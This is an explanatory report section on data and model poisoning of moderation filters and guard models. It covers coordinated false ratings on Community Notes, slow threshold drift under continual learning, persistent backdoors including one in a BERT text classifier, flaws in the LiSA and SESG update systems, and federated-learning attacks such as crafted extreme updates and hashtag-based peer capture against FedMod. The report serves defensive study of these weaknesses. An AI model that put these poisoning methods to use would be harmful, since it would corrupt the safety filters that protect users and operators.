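Reputation can fail completely if it measures agreement with other users instead of with independent reviewers. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. The code excludes raters who agree with the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. This worked well while dishonest raters were fairly rare. But when about 12% of all raters consistently marked down helpful notes, their ratings changed the final decisions. The code then no longer classed these raters as inaccurate, and it published none of the truly helpful notes.

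A coordinated group that marked down only notes with one political leaning had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all the helpful notes with that leaning. Other helpful notes were unaffected. As few as 5% of raters could be enough when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side.

The public data that Truong and colleagues used contained about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 accounts. But the simulation spread the dishonest raters across notes at random, whereas real attackers can all rate the same few notes, as the five accounts in the British election did.

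Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sharp drop in published notes from one side. In their simulation, the publication rate for targeted notes fell from about 20% to 1%. The operator would need to classify the notes independently of the model, because the attack also makes the model worse at estimating their leaning.

### Limits on each source

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving repeated reports less weight. For example, an operator could count a user's first report as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. One hundred reports from one account would then count as about 5.2, but one report from each of 100 accounts would still count as 100. These limits stop one busy user from dominating the training data, but a coordinated group can avoid them by using more accounts.

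Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the security company Kaspersky tested a neural network that quarantines suspicious email. The network learns from the verdicts of Kaspersky's other spam filters, so an attacker can obtain false labels without anyone reporting a message. The testers added obvious spam with technical headers resembling those in a chosen company's email. Once this spam exceeded 5% of the training data, the network tended to quarantine the company's real mail, although its overall accuracy measures hardly changed.

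In a training set of 100 million emails, 5% would be 5 million messages, and the testers thought Kaspersky's monitoring would probably notice that many. A backdoor attack needed only 0.1%, or 100,000 messages. Limiting the share of data from a small group of addresses would make both attacks harder, but an attacker could send the messages from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers with many addresses.

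Caps can also change the results when nobody is cheating. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites evidence that Community Notes contributors on X disproportionately rate content they disagree with. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that the most active contributors were also the most polarised, and that excluding even a small fraction of them substantially changed which notes appeared. A cap might therefore make the ratings more representative, but it would also discard many honest ratings.

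A system that chooses who votes is harder for attackers to manipulate. X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings that it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if this score differs too much from the ordinary one. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of users for each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost per note from about $30 to $3,000. An email provider could similarly ask randomly chosen users about randomly chosen messages. Their answers would also cover messages that nobody would otherwise have reported or rescued.

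### Honest groups that report together

People targeted by the same attack often report it together. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) mentions earlier research on Taylor Swift fans who reported sexual deepfakes of her on X, and also mentions fans of Chinese celebrities who coordinated reports on Weibo to remove criticism. Both campaigns could produce a sudden burst of reports from connected accounts, so an operator cannot tell them apart by numbers and timing alone.

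Reputation weights can put victims at a disadvantage. If 50 members of a small community report a threat and each has a weight of 0.1 because they have rarely reported anything, their reports add up to 5. The threshold in the earlier example was 20, which 21 patient attackers could reach. Members may have even less weight if reviewers rejected their past reports, perhaps because the reviewers did not recognise a slur. If the operator counted accounts that act together as one source, the 50 reports would count as one.

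Detecting fraudulent accounts has a similar drawback, because it also flags some honest ones. Ramachandran and colleagues reported a false positive rate of only 0.17%, but at that rate a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly suspect 170,000 of them.

Requiring agreement between opposing groups may also leave some victims without help, because a group attacked over a divisive political issue may struggle to get support from the other side. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* and concluded that the requirement leads to too little moderation of polarising content.

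In a survey experiment with 2,936 Americans, Shim and Jhaver found that users want protection from false reports. They also argue that platforms should treat reports consistently whoever sends them, which is difficult to reconcile with weighting reports by the sender's reputation. Some participants wanted to be told promptly what happened to their reports. This would help honest users learn the rules, but would also help attackers find out which of their accounts had influence.

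Bursztein advises operators to check whether reports are genuine and consider other evidence before imposing penalties. Operators can apply the same principle to training labels. A burst of reports, even from accounts with little weight, can quickly send a post to a human reviewer, whose decision can then become the label. The 50 community members would get a review despite their low total weight, while 200 false reports about one post would usually lead to one unnecessary review instead of a false label. Attackers could still flood the queue by reporting thousands of different posts, and a threat would stay visible until someone reviewed it. Reviewers would also need to understand the community's language well enough to recognise the threat.

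## What happens when a filter keeps learning

A filter that never changes gets worse over time because the content it judges changes. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen that supplies a guard model to other businesses. In the months after Sangfor released a version on 30 March 2026, customers' traffic included harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, a form the model had not learned to recognise. It also included misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which looked like ordinary text but concerned a subject missing from the training data. The model's F1 score on this misinformation was about 22 out of 100. Sangfor's staff used to find each new threat, label fresh data and retrain the model by hand, and could deal with only three or four threats a month.

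Continual learning means updating a model repeatedly as new data arrives instead of training it once. Most of the poisoning experiments described so far involved a single round of training. Repeated training changes the risk because small shifts can add up, the filter's own decisions can influence what it learns next, and later clean data may or may not undo the attack.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, gave an early formal account of the difference. They studied a model that takes one small step after each example:

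wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ; xₜ, yₜ)

Here wₜ is the model's parameters after t steps, ηₜ is the step size, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the new example. A learner that finds the best fit to a whole dataset gets the same answer regardless of the order of the examples. In step-by-step learning, each example affects every later version of the model, so an attacker can gain by choosing when to act. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish an attacker who cares only about the final version from one who wants to do damage throughout, as someone attacking a filter in daily use might. Models whose step size shrank quickly were more vulnerable, perhaps because later examples could do little to correct the effect of early ones. The attacker in this study knows all the data and its order in advance, so the results describe a worst case.

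### Small shifts that add up

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a filter can drift. The filter blocks content that scores above a threshold, and each week the operator moves the threshold by 0.1 times the average pull of the new data. An example's pull is the distance and direction from the current threshold to where that example would put it. Hostile examples make up 5% of the data. They always score 0.4 above the current threshold and are labelled "acceptable", so they pull the threshold up.

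Suppose the filter labels all the honest data itself. It calls everything above the threshold prohibited and everything below it acceptable, so the current threshold already fits these labels perfectly and the honest data exerts no pull. The weekly change is then

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.002

After 52 weeks the threshold has risen by about 0.10. An alarm that triggers when the threshold moves by more than 0.01 in a week would not go off at any point in the year, even though the total change is ten times that limit. In the earlier table of 10,000 posts, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 doubled the false negatives from 50 to 100, so raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would probably let through some of those 50 extra posts.

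Now suppose that independent reviewers label the honest data, and that their labels pull the threshold back towards its original value. If d is the distance it has drifted, the weekly change is

0.1 × (0.05 × 0.4 − 0.95 × d)

The drift stops when the two pulls balance, at d = 0.02/0.95, or about 0.021. The table also includes a case where reviewers label only a tenth of the honest data and the filter labels the rest.

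| Time | Filter labels all honest data | Reviewers label a tenth | Reviewers label all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10 weeks | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| 26 weeks | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.019 |
| 52 weeks | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.021 |
| Eventually | No limit | 0.21 | 0.021 |

Reviewing a tenth of the data makes little difference in the first year. The operator could bring the limit back to 0.021 by giving each reviewed example ten times its normal weight. Comparing each new threshold with the original instead of last week's would also help. With self-labelled data, an alarm set at a total change of 0.01 would then sound in the sixth week.

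The model leaves out a great deal. A real filter has many parameters, and honest content changes from week to week, so an operator would struggle to tell a shift of 0.002 from ordinary variation. The model also assumes that the attacker always knows the current threshold and supplies exactly 5% of the data, and that scores have no maximum, though real scores do. The filter would label the attacker's examples prohibited, so the attacker needs another source of labels, such as false "not spam" votes. Weighting reports by reputation would reduce the influence of those votes.

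### When verdicts decide which content gets a label

In the drift model, data the filter labelled itself didn't help correct the threshold, but it did no other harm. A filter's verdicts can do more damage when they determine which content people review.

Suppose users publish 100 abusive posts on one subject each week. The filter flags 80 of them, and reviewers label all 80 correctly. An attacker adds ten false labels, which make up 11% of the week's 90 labels on that subject. If the next update causes the filter to flag only 40 of the 100 posts, reviewers supply only 40 correct labels, and ten false labels make up 20% of the total. The attacker's share has nearly doubled without extra work, and the following update may be worse.

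False positives can have a similar effect. If a filter starts blocking harmless posts from one community, some members may stop posting, and the operator then collects fewer acceptable examples from that community.

An operator can weaken this loop by sending reviewers a random sample of posts, regardless of how the filter classified them, but the sample will include few posts on rare subjects.

### Why accuracy may give no warning

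Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, analysed a model that keeps learning from labels an attacker has altered. In their set-up, a "teacher" supplies correct labels, the attacker moves the labels in each batch part of the way towards false ones, and a "student" model updates on the result. The attacker wants the student to learn a chosen false rule, but also pays a cost for altering labels, and a number C sets how high that cost is. For a simple linear model that learns from very large batches, the student ends up at a fraction d of the distance from the correct rule to the attacker's:

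d = 1 / (1 + C)

Suppose the attacker wants to reverse every verdict, and the student decides by whether a score is above or below zero. The student's score for any item is then (1 − 2d) times the correct score. At d = 0.45, the scores have shrunk to a tenth of their correct size but every verdict is still right, while at d = 0.55 every verdict is wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to zero as C drops below 1, with no gradual decline. In this simple model, monitoring the size of the scores would reveal the problem much earlier than counting mistakes.

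Margiotta and colleagues then tested the attack on handwritten 1s and 7s and on photographs of cats and dogs, but not on text. Accuracy again fell steeply beyond a certain attack strength in all four types of model they tried, though less abruptly than in the theory.

Small batches made the attack more effective, because an attacker who chooses one alteration for a whole batch can fit it more closely to a few examples. With batches of P examples, the linear model's average position becomes

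d = 1 / [1 + C × P/(P + 2)]

At C = 1, d is 0.75 for batches of one example, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. In the simple models, an attacker who planned only one step ahead did almost as well as one who knew all the future data, so hiding future data would offer little protection.

Clean data helps more. If the attacker can alter only a fraction ρ of each large batch, and does not adjust for the clean data in the rest, C in the first formula effectively becomes C/ρ. At C = 1 and ρ = 10%, d falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. This is a reason to mix in examples that outsiders cannot influence. The analysis also assumes that the attacker sees the model's current parameters, which a spammer normally cannot do.

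A model can be close to collapse without a long decline beforehand. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that secretly prepares a model and then breaks it with a single update. As in the misogyny study, the attack depends on gradients. Training on one batch normally improves performance on other data because their gradients point in similar directions, but it worsens performance if the gradients oppose each other. During the preparation, the attacker keeps the model's accuracy normal while making the gradient for one chosen batch oppose the gradient for other data. Training on that batch then does great damage, even if nobody has altered it.

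Pang and colleagues tested this only on images. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 20,000 clean steps, and it reached 83.38% accuracy. After 1,000 manipulated steps, accuracy was still 82.09%. One more update, on an unaltered batch, reduced it to 27.66%. Without the manipulated steps beforehand, a single poisoned batch reduced accuracy only to 72.07%.

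Those figures come from a simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker could tamper with the updates that participants send each round. In a second simulation, the attacker could only make small changes to the training images, as an outsider might. The largest fall there was about 12 percentage points, and about 6 when the attacker altered 10% of each batch. The attacker still needed to see the model's parameters and know which batch would come last.

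Limiting the size of each update also weakened the attack. With a limit ten times as strict, accuracy after the final update was 69.54%, and with one a hundred times as strict it was 80.98%. But stricter limits also slow learning from legitimate data. An operator who tests each version before releasing it could discard the broken one, so a sudden collapse is mainly a danger for systems that apply every update immediately.

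### Whether clean data removes a backdoor

Continued training can also work against an attacker. A neural network that learns a series of tasks tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and it may lose a backdoor the same way. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three existing kinds of backdoor in an image classifier during the first of five tasks. All three stopped working after two or three more tasks.

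Continual-learning methods try to prevent forgetting. Some penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, and others mix in old examples or imitations of them. Guo and colleagues compared the parts of a network that were important for its first task with parts chosen at random. Over four later tasks, the important parts changed by 0.05 on average and the random ones by 0.36. A backdoor placed in the important parts lasted much longer. Its success rate on images was about 90% across six continual-learning methods. After the researchers adapted the attack to evade two defences that look for backdoors, those defences lowered the success rate by no more than about 2%.

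They also ran one test on text. A classifier built on BERT learned to sort newsgroup posts by subject in ten tasks, with two subjects in each. In the first task, the attacker added a chosen name to 10% of the posts about one sport and labelled them as posts about another. The classifier put posts containing the name in the wrong category 93.4% of the time on average, and still did so 85% of the time at the last task. The backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point per task. However, the continual-learning method in this test uses a different set of neurons for each task, so later training may have barely changed the ones that held the backdoor. A filter that updates all its parameters every week might lose the backdoor sooner.

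The attacks also require far more access than a platform's users have. In one version, the attacker controls the whole training process for one task, and in the other, the attacker has tampered with the code that calculates the loss. A dishonest supplier of models or training software could do either. The evidence on backdoors planted through data alone is mixed. The three ordinary image backdoors faded fairly quickly, but the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in a language model weakened only slowly, so several clean updates are poor evidence that a backdoor is gone.

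### One poisoned batch among many

A planted batch can also damage what a model learned earlier and what it learns later. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can alter the data for only one task and never sees the model or any other data. "Exemplar-free" means the operator keeps no examples from earlier tasks. The attacker applied ordinary image distortions, such as blur, and left the labels correct.

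One attack distorted every image in half of the task's classes. The model could then tell the classes apart by the distortion, without learning as much about what the objects looked like. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, without and with the attack. The network learned the ten classes either all at once or two at a time, and the attacker distorted one class in the third pair.

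| Training | Earlier classes | Poisoned pair | Later classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 93.4 → 93.8 | 93.6 → 46.2 | 92.4 → 92.7 |
| Two classes at a time | 62.3 → 43.8 | 50.2 → 41.9 | 63.9 → 50.2 |

When the network learned all the classes together, the damage stayed within the poisoned pair. When it learned them in stages, accuracy fell by 18.5 percentage points on the earlier classes and 13.7 on the later ones, because training no longer included clean images of the other classes to keep its predictions for them stable. A second continual-learning method lost less accuracy overall, but its accuracy started too low to fall much further.

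Pawlak and colleagues tested only images, and their attack required distorting nearly all the images in the affected classes. Distorting 80% was much less effective than distorting all of them. In moderation, the closest parallel might be a small update for a new language or a new kind of abuse, where one contractor supplies most of the data. Even an attacker who controlled nearly the whole update might poison only a small share of the filter's total training data.

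As with false labels, testing on examples set aside from the same batch would not reveal the attack. Pawlak and colleagues instead save a copy of the model before each task, check how training has changed the network's internal activity, and restore the copy if the change looks abnormal. The check caught 80% of attacks that distorted all of a task's classes and 60% of those that distorted half.

Only 8% of the tasks in this test were poisoned, so calling every task clean would have been right 92% of the time. The check was right 92.3% of the time for the first kind of attack and 86.2% for the second. For the second kind, the figures imply that in every 100 tasks, the check would catch about five of the eight poisoned ones and wrongly reject about eleven clean ones. Rejecting a clean update can leave a filter without protection against a new threat.

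Keeping old examples made the attack much less effective, because training then became more like learning everything at once. This works only if the stored examples are clean, which Pawlak and colleagues assumed.

### Sangfor's retraining system

Sangfor's current update system, SESG, keeps its old training examples. Since April 2026 it has been the company's main way of updating its 1.7-billion-parameter guard model. Updating quickly carries its own risk. In their study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Huang and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 1% against a guard model that is rapidly retrained to recognise new attacks, and succeeded in poisoning it.

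SESG starts a round of training only after Sangfor's security staff confirm that a new threat is real. They learn of threats from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. The software also searches live traffic for unfamiliar content. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers and measures the average distance between that list and those of the ten most similar training examples. It then groups the most unusual conversations and sends a group to the staff once it contains at least 30. The staff decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people write about, or noise.

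After staff confirm a threat, language models generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples from at least 30 examples. Other automated checks test for wrong labels and gaps in coverage. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that human confirmation has a drawback, but Sangfor keeps it to make the process "hard to poison". The software that flags a possible threat therefore cannot also confirm it. A staff mistake during confirmation could have a large effect because a few dozen examples shape thousands of samples.

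SESG then uses the existing model to help choose the training set. It keeps every sample that the model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, but only some of those the model already handles well. This saves time and focuses training on real weaknesses. It could also increase the influence of a false label that got past the earlier checks, because a correct prediction won't match the false label and the sample will look difficult. In the gambling round, SESG kept 2,740 of 4,000 samples. If 40 of the original samples had been mislabeled and SESG had kept all of them, their share would have risen from 1% to about 1.5%.

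Each round trains a fresh model from the same base, using the samples kept from all earlier rounds. If a round goes wrong, Sangfor can return to the previous version without carrying over any damage in the weights. But planted samples that nobody noticed would remain in the collection and affect every later version until someone removed them.

A new version qualifies for release if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. SESG measures any fall from the version then in use, so the drift problem could return. A score that fell by 5 points in each of six rounds would end up 30 points lower, even though every version had passed. Nothing like this happened in the reported rounds, and the score for classical Chinese was 96.65 in the first updated version and 96.24 in the sixth.

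A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. After two failed rounds, staff took over the remaining one, an attack in a language with little available text. On the misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the F1 score rose from about 22 to 99. These results measure how well the system adapts to new threats, not whether an attacker could poison it.

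### Learning rules around a fixed model

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and update only the guidance it receives. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system for guard models that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as sharing private information. When users report mistakes, a language model turns the reports into general written rules. The guard model then receives the most relevant rules for each new case. If the system finds no suitable rule, the guard model decides as it did originally.

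LiSA does not use a general rule until enough evidence supports it. It counts the reports that agree with the rule, s, and those that contradict it, c, and calculates a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right:

confidence = 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each accuracy is for the rule, given the reports, if every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. The true accuracy has a 95% probability of exceeding the 5% quantile. When no report contradicts the rule, the formula simplifies to 0.05^(1/(s + 1)). LiSA uses a rule if its confidence is at least 0.55.

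| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Share in support | Confidence | Does LiSA use the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 0.47 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 0.48 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three sets of text-only test cases about privacy and harmful actions. The guard model's average F1 score was 0.818 without any rules and 0.962 with LiSA. When they reversed 20% of the reported labels at random, the score with LiSA was still 0.917. With the same errors, it fell to 0.854 if the system used general rules without checking their confidence, and to 0.883 if it considered only the share of reports supporting a rule. The cautious estimate therefore protects against random errors.

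Coordinated reports cause a different problem because the formula treats each report as separate evidence. If each report independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that five particular reports are all wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. But if one person controls all five accounts, that person can make all five reports wrong at will. The formula gives a rule a confidence of 0.76 after ten reports from such a person, although they deserve no more trust than a single report, which would give 0.22.

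Attackers can also concentrate false reports on one subject, as in other targeted poisoning. Ten false reports among 1,000 may be the only reports about a particular company, whereas random errors are rarely concentrated on one subject.

The experiment also left out the most obvious kind of false report, in which an attacker trying to change the filter complains about a correct decision. The system received reports only about cases that the guard model had misjudged. With only two possible verdicts, reversing the correct label reproduced the guard model's wrong answer, so every false report matched an existing mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong.

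Honest users can undo some of the damage. If ten coordinated reports create a rule, three contradicting reports lower its confidence below 0.55 and LiSA stops using it. But those users have to notice the mistake and report it, and the attacker can add more accounts.

The requirement for five reports is also weaker than it appears. In the experiments, the system wrote new rules from each day's reports as a batch. A rule for the guard model to allow something started with one supporting report for every case that day whose corrected label was "allow", even if the case was unrelated to the rule. On a day when most reports had the same corrected label, a rule based on a single false report could have started with enough support to take effect.

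LiSA also writes narrower rules for groups of similar cases with conflicting labels, and these rules do not have to reach the confidence threshold. One report of each kind is enough to create such a group. The guard model receives the number of reports supporting each narrow rule, but it may still follow one that rests on a single false report. Applying the threshold to these rules would be safer, but it could reduce accuracy. Removing all the narrow rules lowered the F1 score on clean reports from 0.962 to 0.931.

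## What happens when several parties train a filter together

Sangfor's staff can read examples of a new threat before their filter learns from them. In federated learning, participants keep their data to themselves, so the training coordinator has to accept or reject each contribution without seeing the data used to produce it.

### One round of federated averaging

Most federated systems combine contributions by federated averaging. In each round, the coordinator sends the current model to some or all of the participants. Each one trains its copy for a while on its own labelled posts, subtracts the old parameters from the new ones, and sends back the difference, called an update. The coordinator then averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, write this step as

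Gₜ = Gₜ₋₁ + Σ wᵢ Δᵢ

Gₜ is the shared model after round t, Δᵢ is participant i's update, and wᵢ is that participant's share of the training data used in the round. A participant with 1,000 posts gets ten times the weight of one with 100. The coordinator never sees the posts, so a participant may be able to gain weight by overstating how many it has. If nine participants have 100 posts each and a tenth claims to have 1,000, the tenth participant's update gets more than half of the total weight.

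### Why moderators want it

Some of the content a filter should learn from is private. *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation* (Leonidou, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that would train a filter for harmful tweets on users' devices. A browser add-on would collect tweets from the user's feed, the user and an automatic labeller would label them, and only updates to the filter would leave the device.

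A simulation of the system divided public collections of tweets among artificial participants. After 20 rounds with 50 participants, the filter reached an AUC of about 83%. AUC is the probability that a filter scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one. Training on all the tweets in one place gave a result about 10% better. With only ten participants, or only 100 tweets per participant instead of 1,000, the AUC was still about 81%. Every artificial participant had the same proportion of harmful tweets, which real users would not. The design guards against people who try to extract private data but not against poisoning, even though a hostile user could choose both the tweets and the labels on their own device.

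Federated learning can also help when labels are scarce, but with very few labels it can make a filter worse. *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities* (Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2024) simulated four participants, each with a few sentences about one group in Afrikaans or Russian. With nine labelled sentences per participant, training together raised the F1 score by 0.01 to 0.06 over training alone. With three, it lowered the score in five of eight comparisons.

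Small social networks often lack labeled posts and staff. Volunteers run many of the servers on Mastodon, a microblogging network with no central operator, and they control only the data on their own servers. If each volunteer labels a few posts, federated learning lets them benefit from one another's labels without sharing the posts.

### What an attacker can send

An attacker who poisons only a participant's data still has to let the normal software compute the update, which limits what the update can contain. For example, some steps in a network pick the larger of two numbers, and the gradient of such a step is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the participant's software, so they can skip training and send any numbers they like.

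Take a single parameter of the shared filter, the weight it gives to one word. A positive change makes posts with that word look more abusive. Ten participants have equal influence, and nine of them send +0.1. The tenth wants the average to be −0.5, so it solves

(9 × 0.1 + x) / 10 = −0.5

and sends x = −5.9. The attacker has to estimate what the others will send, but a rough estimate is enough to push the average in the wrong direction.

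A coordinator that sees all ten numbers would notice −5.9 immediately. Many designs hide the individual updates from the coordinator, because an update can reveal something about the data that produced it. Under secure aggregation, the coordinator learns only the total. In a simple version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel when the coordinator adds everything up. In the example, the coordinator would learn that the total was −5.0, but not whether one participant had sent −5.9 or all ten had sent −0.5.

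Secure aggregation is less common in practice than in research. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine industrial platforms for federated learning and found that four offered it. Only two offered any defence against poisoned updates, and most simply averaged all those they received.

### Limiting and outvoting extreme updates

Robust aggregation means combining participants' updates so that a few extreme ones have limited effect. One method, norm clipping, shrinks any update larger than a limit τ:

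clipped update = Δ × min(1, τ / ‖Δ‖)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update across all its parameters. If the limit in the example is 0.2, the attacker's −5.9 becomes −0.2 and the average is (0.9 − 0.2)/10 = +0.07. Another method takes the median of each parameter instead of the average, which gives +0.1. The next table shows the results when more of the ten participants send −5.9.

| Hostile participants | Average | Average after clipping | Median |
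|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | +0.07 | +0.1 |
| 3 | −1.7 | +0.01 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −2.3 | −0.02 | +0.1 |
| 5 | −2.9 | −0.05 | −2.9 |

Clipping weakens gradually as the number of attackers grows. The median holds until half of the participants are hostile and then fails completely.

Krum, another well-known rule, keeps only the update with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours. All these rules except clipping require access to individual updates, so they conflict with secure aggregation. Participants could clip their own updates before masking them, but a hostile participant would skip this step. Cryptographic proofs can show that a masked update is within the limit, but they require extra computation.

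The median looks perfect in the table because the honest participants all sent the same number. Real updates vary, and an attacker can hide in the variation. *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes an attack called "A Little Is Enough" that does this. Suppose 10 of 50 participants are hostile, and the honest values for one parameter follow a bell curve. The attackers all send a value a quarter of a standard deviation below the honest average. About 16 of the 40 honest values will be lower than that. Those 16 and the 10 hostile values make 26, a majority, so the median falls on the attackers' value, even though none of the hostile updates stands out. With 24 hostile participants, the same calculation allows a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations. A small shift does little in one round, but the attackers can repeat it in every round.

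### When the unusual update is honest

Now suppose the tenth participant is an honest server whose members speak a minority dialect. The word is an insult on the other nine servers but a friendly form of address on this one. Its moderators have labelled hundreds of friendly posts correctly, and its update for the word is −5.9.

The coordinator receives the same ten numbers as before. Clipping gives +0.07 and the median gives +0.1, so the shared filter becomes more likely to block posts containing the word, and it will block more harmless posts from the tenth server's members. The median would still be +0.1 if that server sent a milder update of −0.5. The median discards the server's update because it is unusual, even though no other participant has evidence about the dialect. Clipping keeps some of the server's influence, since its clipped update lowers the total from 0.9 to 0.7.

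An attacker can exploit this without sending anything unusual. In the "mimic" attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, hostile participants copy one honest participant's update. Copying a server whose text is in the majority dialect makes the minority's update look even rarer, and the coordinator cannot distinguish the copies from honest agreement.

Some robust rules also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared several rules on a collection of small photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 participants. Plain averaging and clipping both reached 86.6% accuracy, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. Krum does badly because it keeps one participant's update and discards the rest. These figures are averages over all the photographs, which can hide a large loss on a small group, and none of these comparisons measured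 accuracy on a minority's posts, so the good result for clipping does not show that it treats minorities well.

A rule called FLTrust avoids relying on the majority. The coordinator trains on a small clean dataset of its own and compares the direction of each participant's update with that of its own update. If θ is the angle between them, the participant's weight is proportional to

max(0, cos θ)

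An update that points away from the coordinator's gets a weight of zero. This protects the filter even if most participants are hostile, but the protection depends on the coordinator's dataset. If that dataset has no posts in the minority dialect, or has the wrong labels for them, the honest server may again lose its influence.

Participants can share only part of the model. Ye and colleagues tested filters in which each participant kept the last one to four layers private and shared the layers below. A server with an unusual dialect could then learn general language skills from the others and still make the final decision by its own standards. They consider this approach promising, but it still needs robust aggregation because an attacker can damage the shared layers.

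### FedMod

*Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) tested federated learning on data from Mastodon. The Fediverse is a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts, and Mastodon is its largest platform. Each server's administrators set their own rules, but the server also receives posts from servers with different rules. When the social network Gab joined in 2019, for instance, hate speech spread from it to other servers.

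Zia and colleagues collected 219,577 public posts by 44,840 users from 50 servers between March and June 2023. They chose half of the servers at random from those with more users than average and half from those with fewer. They then built filters for harmful posts, posts by bots, and posts that need a content warning. Users had labelled the bot accounts and content warnings themselves. The labels for harmful posts came from Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity scorer, because the administrators' decisions were not available. A post counted as harmful if it scored above 0.5 on at least one of six measures, and 7.5% of posts did.

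Their system, FedMod, has no coordinator. Each server fine-tunes a multilingual version of BERT on 16 labelled posts at a time, up to a total of 128. After each step, it asks two other servers for their parameters and averages them with its own. By default, a real server would do this once a day. To choose its two peers, the server compares its list of trending hashtags, A, with every other server's list, B, and picks the two with the highest similarity:

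similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of hashtags on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The table gives the average macro-F1 score (the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes) after 128 labelled posts.

| Task | Training alone | Two random peers | Two similar peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Bot posts | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Content warnings | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

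For harmful posts, sharing with similar peers improved the score by 12.69%. Using ten peers instead of two added another 4%, or almost 20% when each server had labelled only 16 posts. Sharing also compensated for random labelling mistakes. With a quarter of every server's training labels reversed, the score fell to 0.55 for training alone but was 0.63 with FedMod.

Averaging the servers' models partly cancels random mistakes but not systematic disagreement, so Zia and colleagues also tested servers with different rules. When half of the servers counted a post as harmful only if it scored above 0.8, the others' average score fell by 2.73%, which could have been chance. In a harsher test, some servers swapped the harmful and harmless labels on all their posts. When 25% of the servers did this, the remaining servers' score fell by 8.21%, to about 0.65, which was still 4.68% better than training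 alone. When 50% did it, sharing was worse than training alone.

Some servers probably lost more than the average. When a quarter of the servers reversed their labels, about 43% of the honest ones would have had at least one such peer if servers had chosen their two peers at random. If all the damage had fallen on that 43%, their scores would have dropped by about 19%. Some damage could spread further, though, because each server's model also contains what it received from its own peers.

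Zia and colleagues describe the reversed labels as deliberately unrealistic and leave malicious participants to future work. The servers in their test reversed their labels but then trained and shared normally, whereas a real attacker could send any parameters. When a server has only two peers, one hostile peer has a lot of influence on the average. If the server and its honest peer each contribute +0.1 and the hostile peer contributes −5.9, the average is −1.9. With ten participants, nine of them contributing +0.1, it would be −0.5.

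An attacker who runs a server could also choose its victims. Trending hashtags are public and depend on what people post, so the attacker can fill the server with posts that use a target's hashtags until FedMod selects that server as a peer. With two such servers, the attacker can supply both of the target's peers, and even a median would not help.

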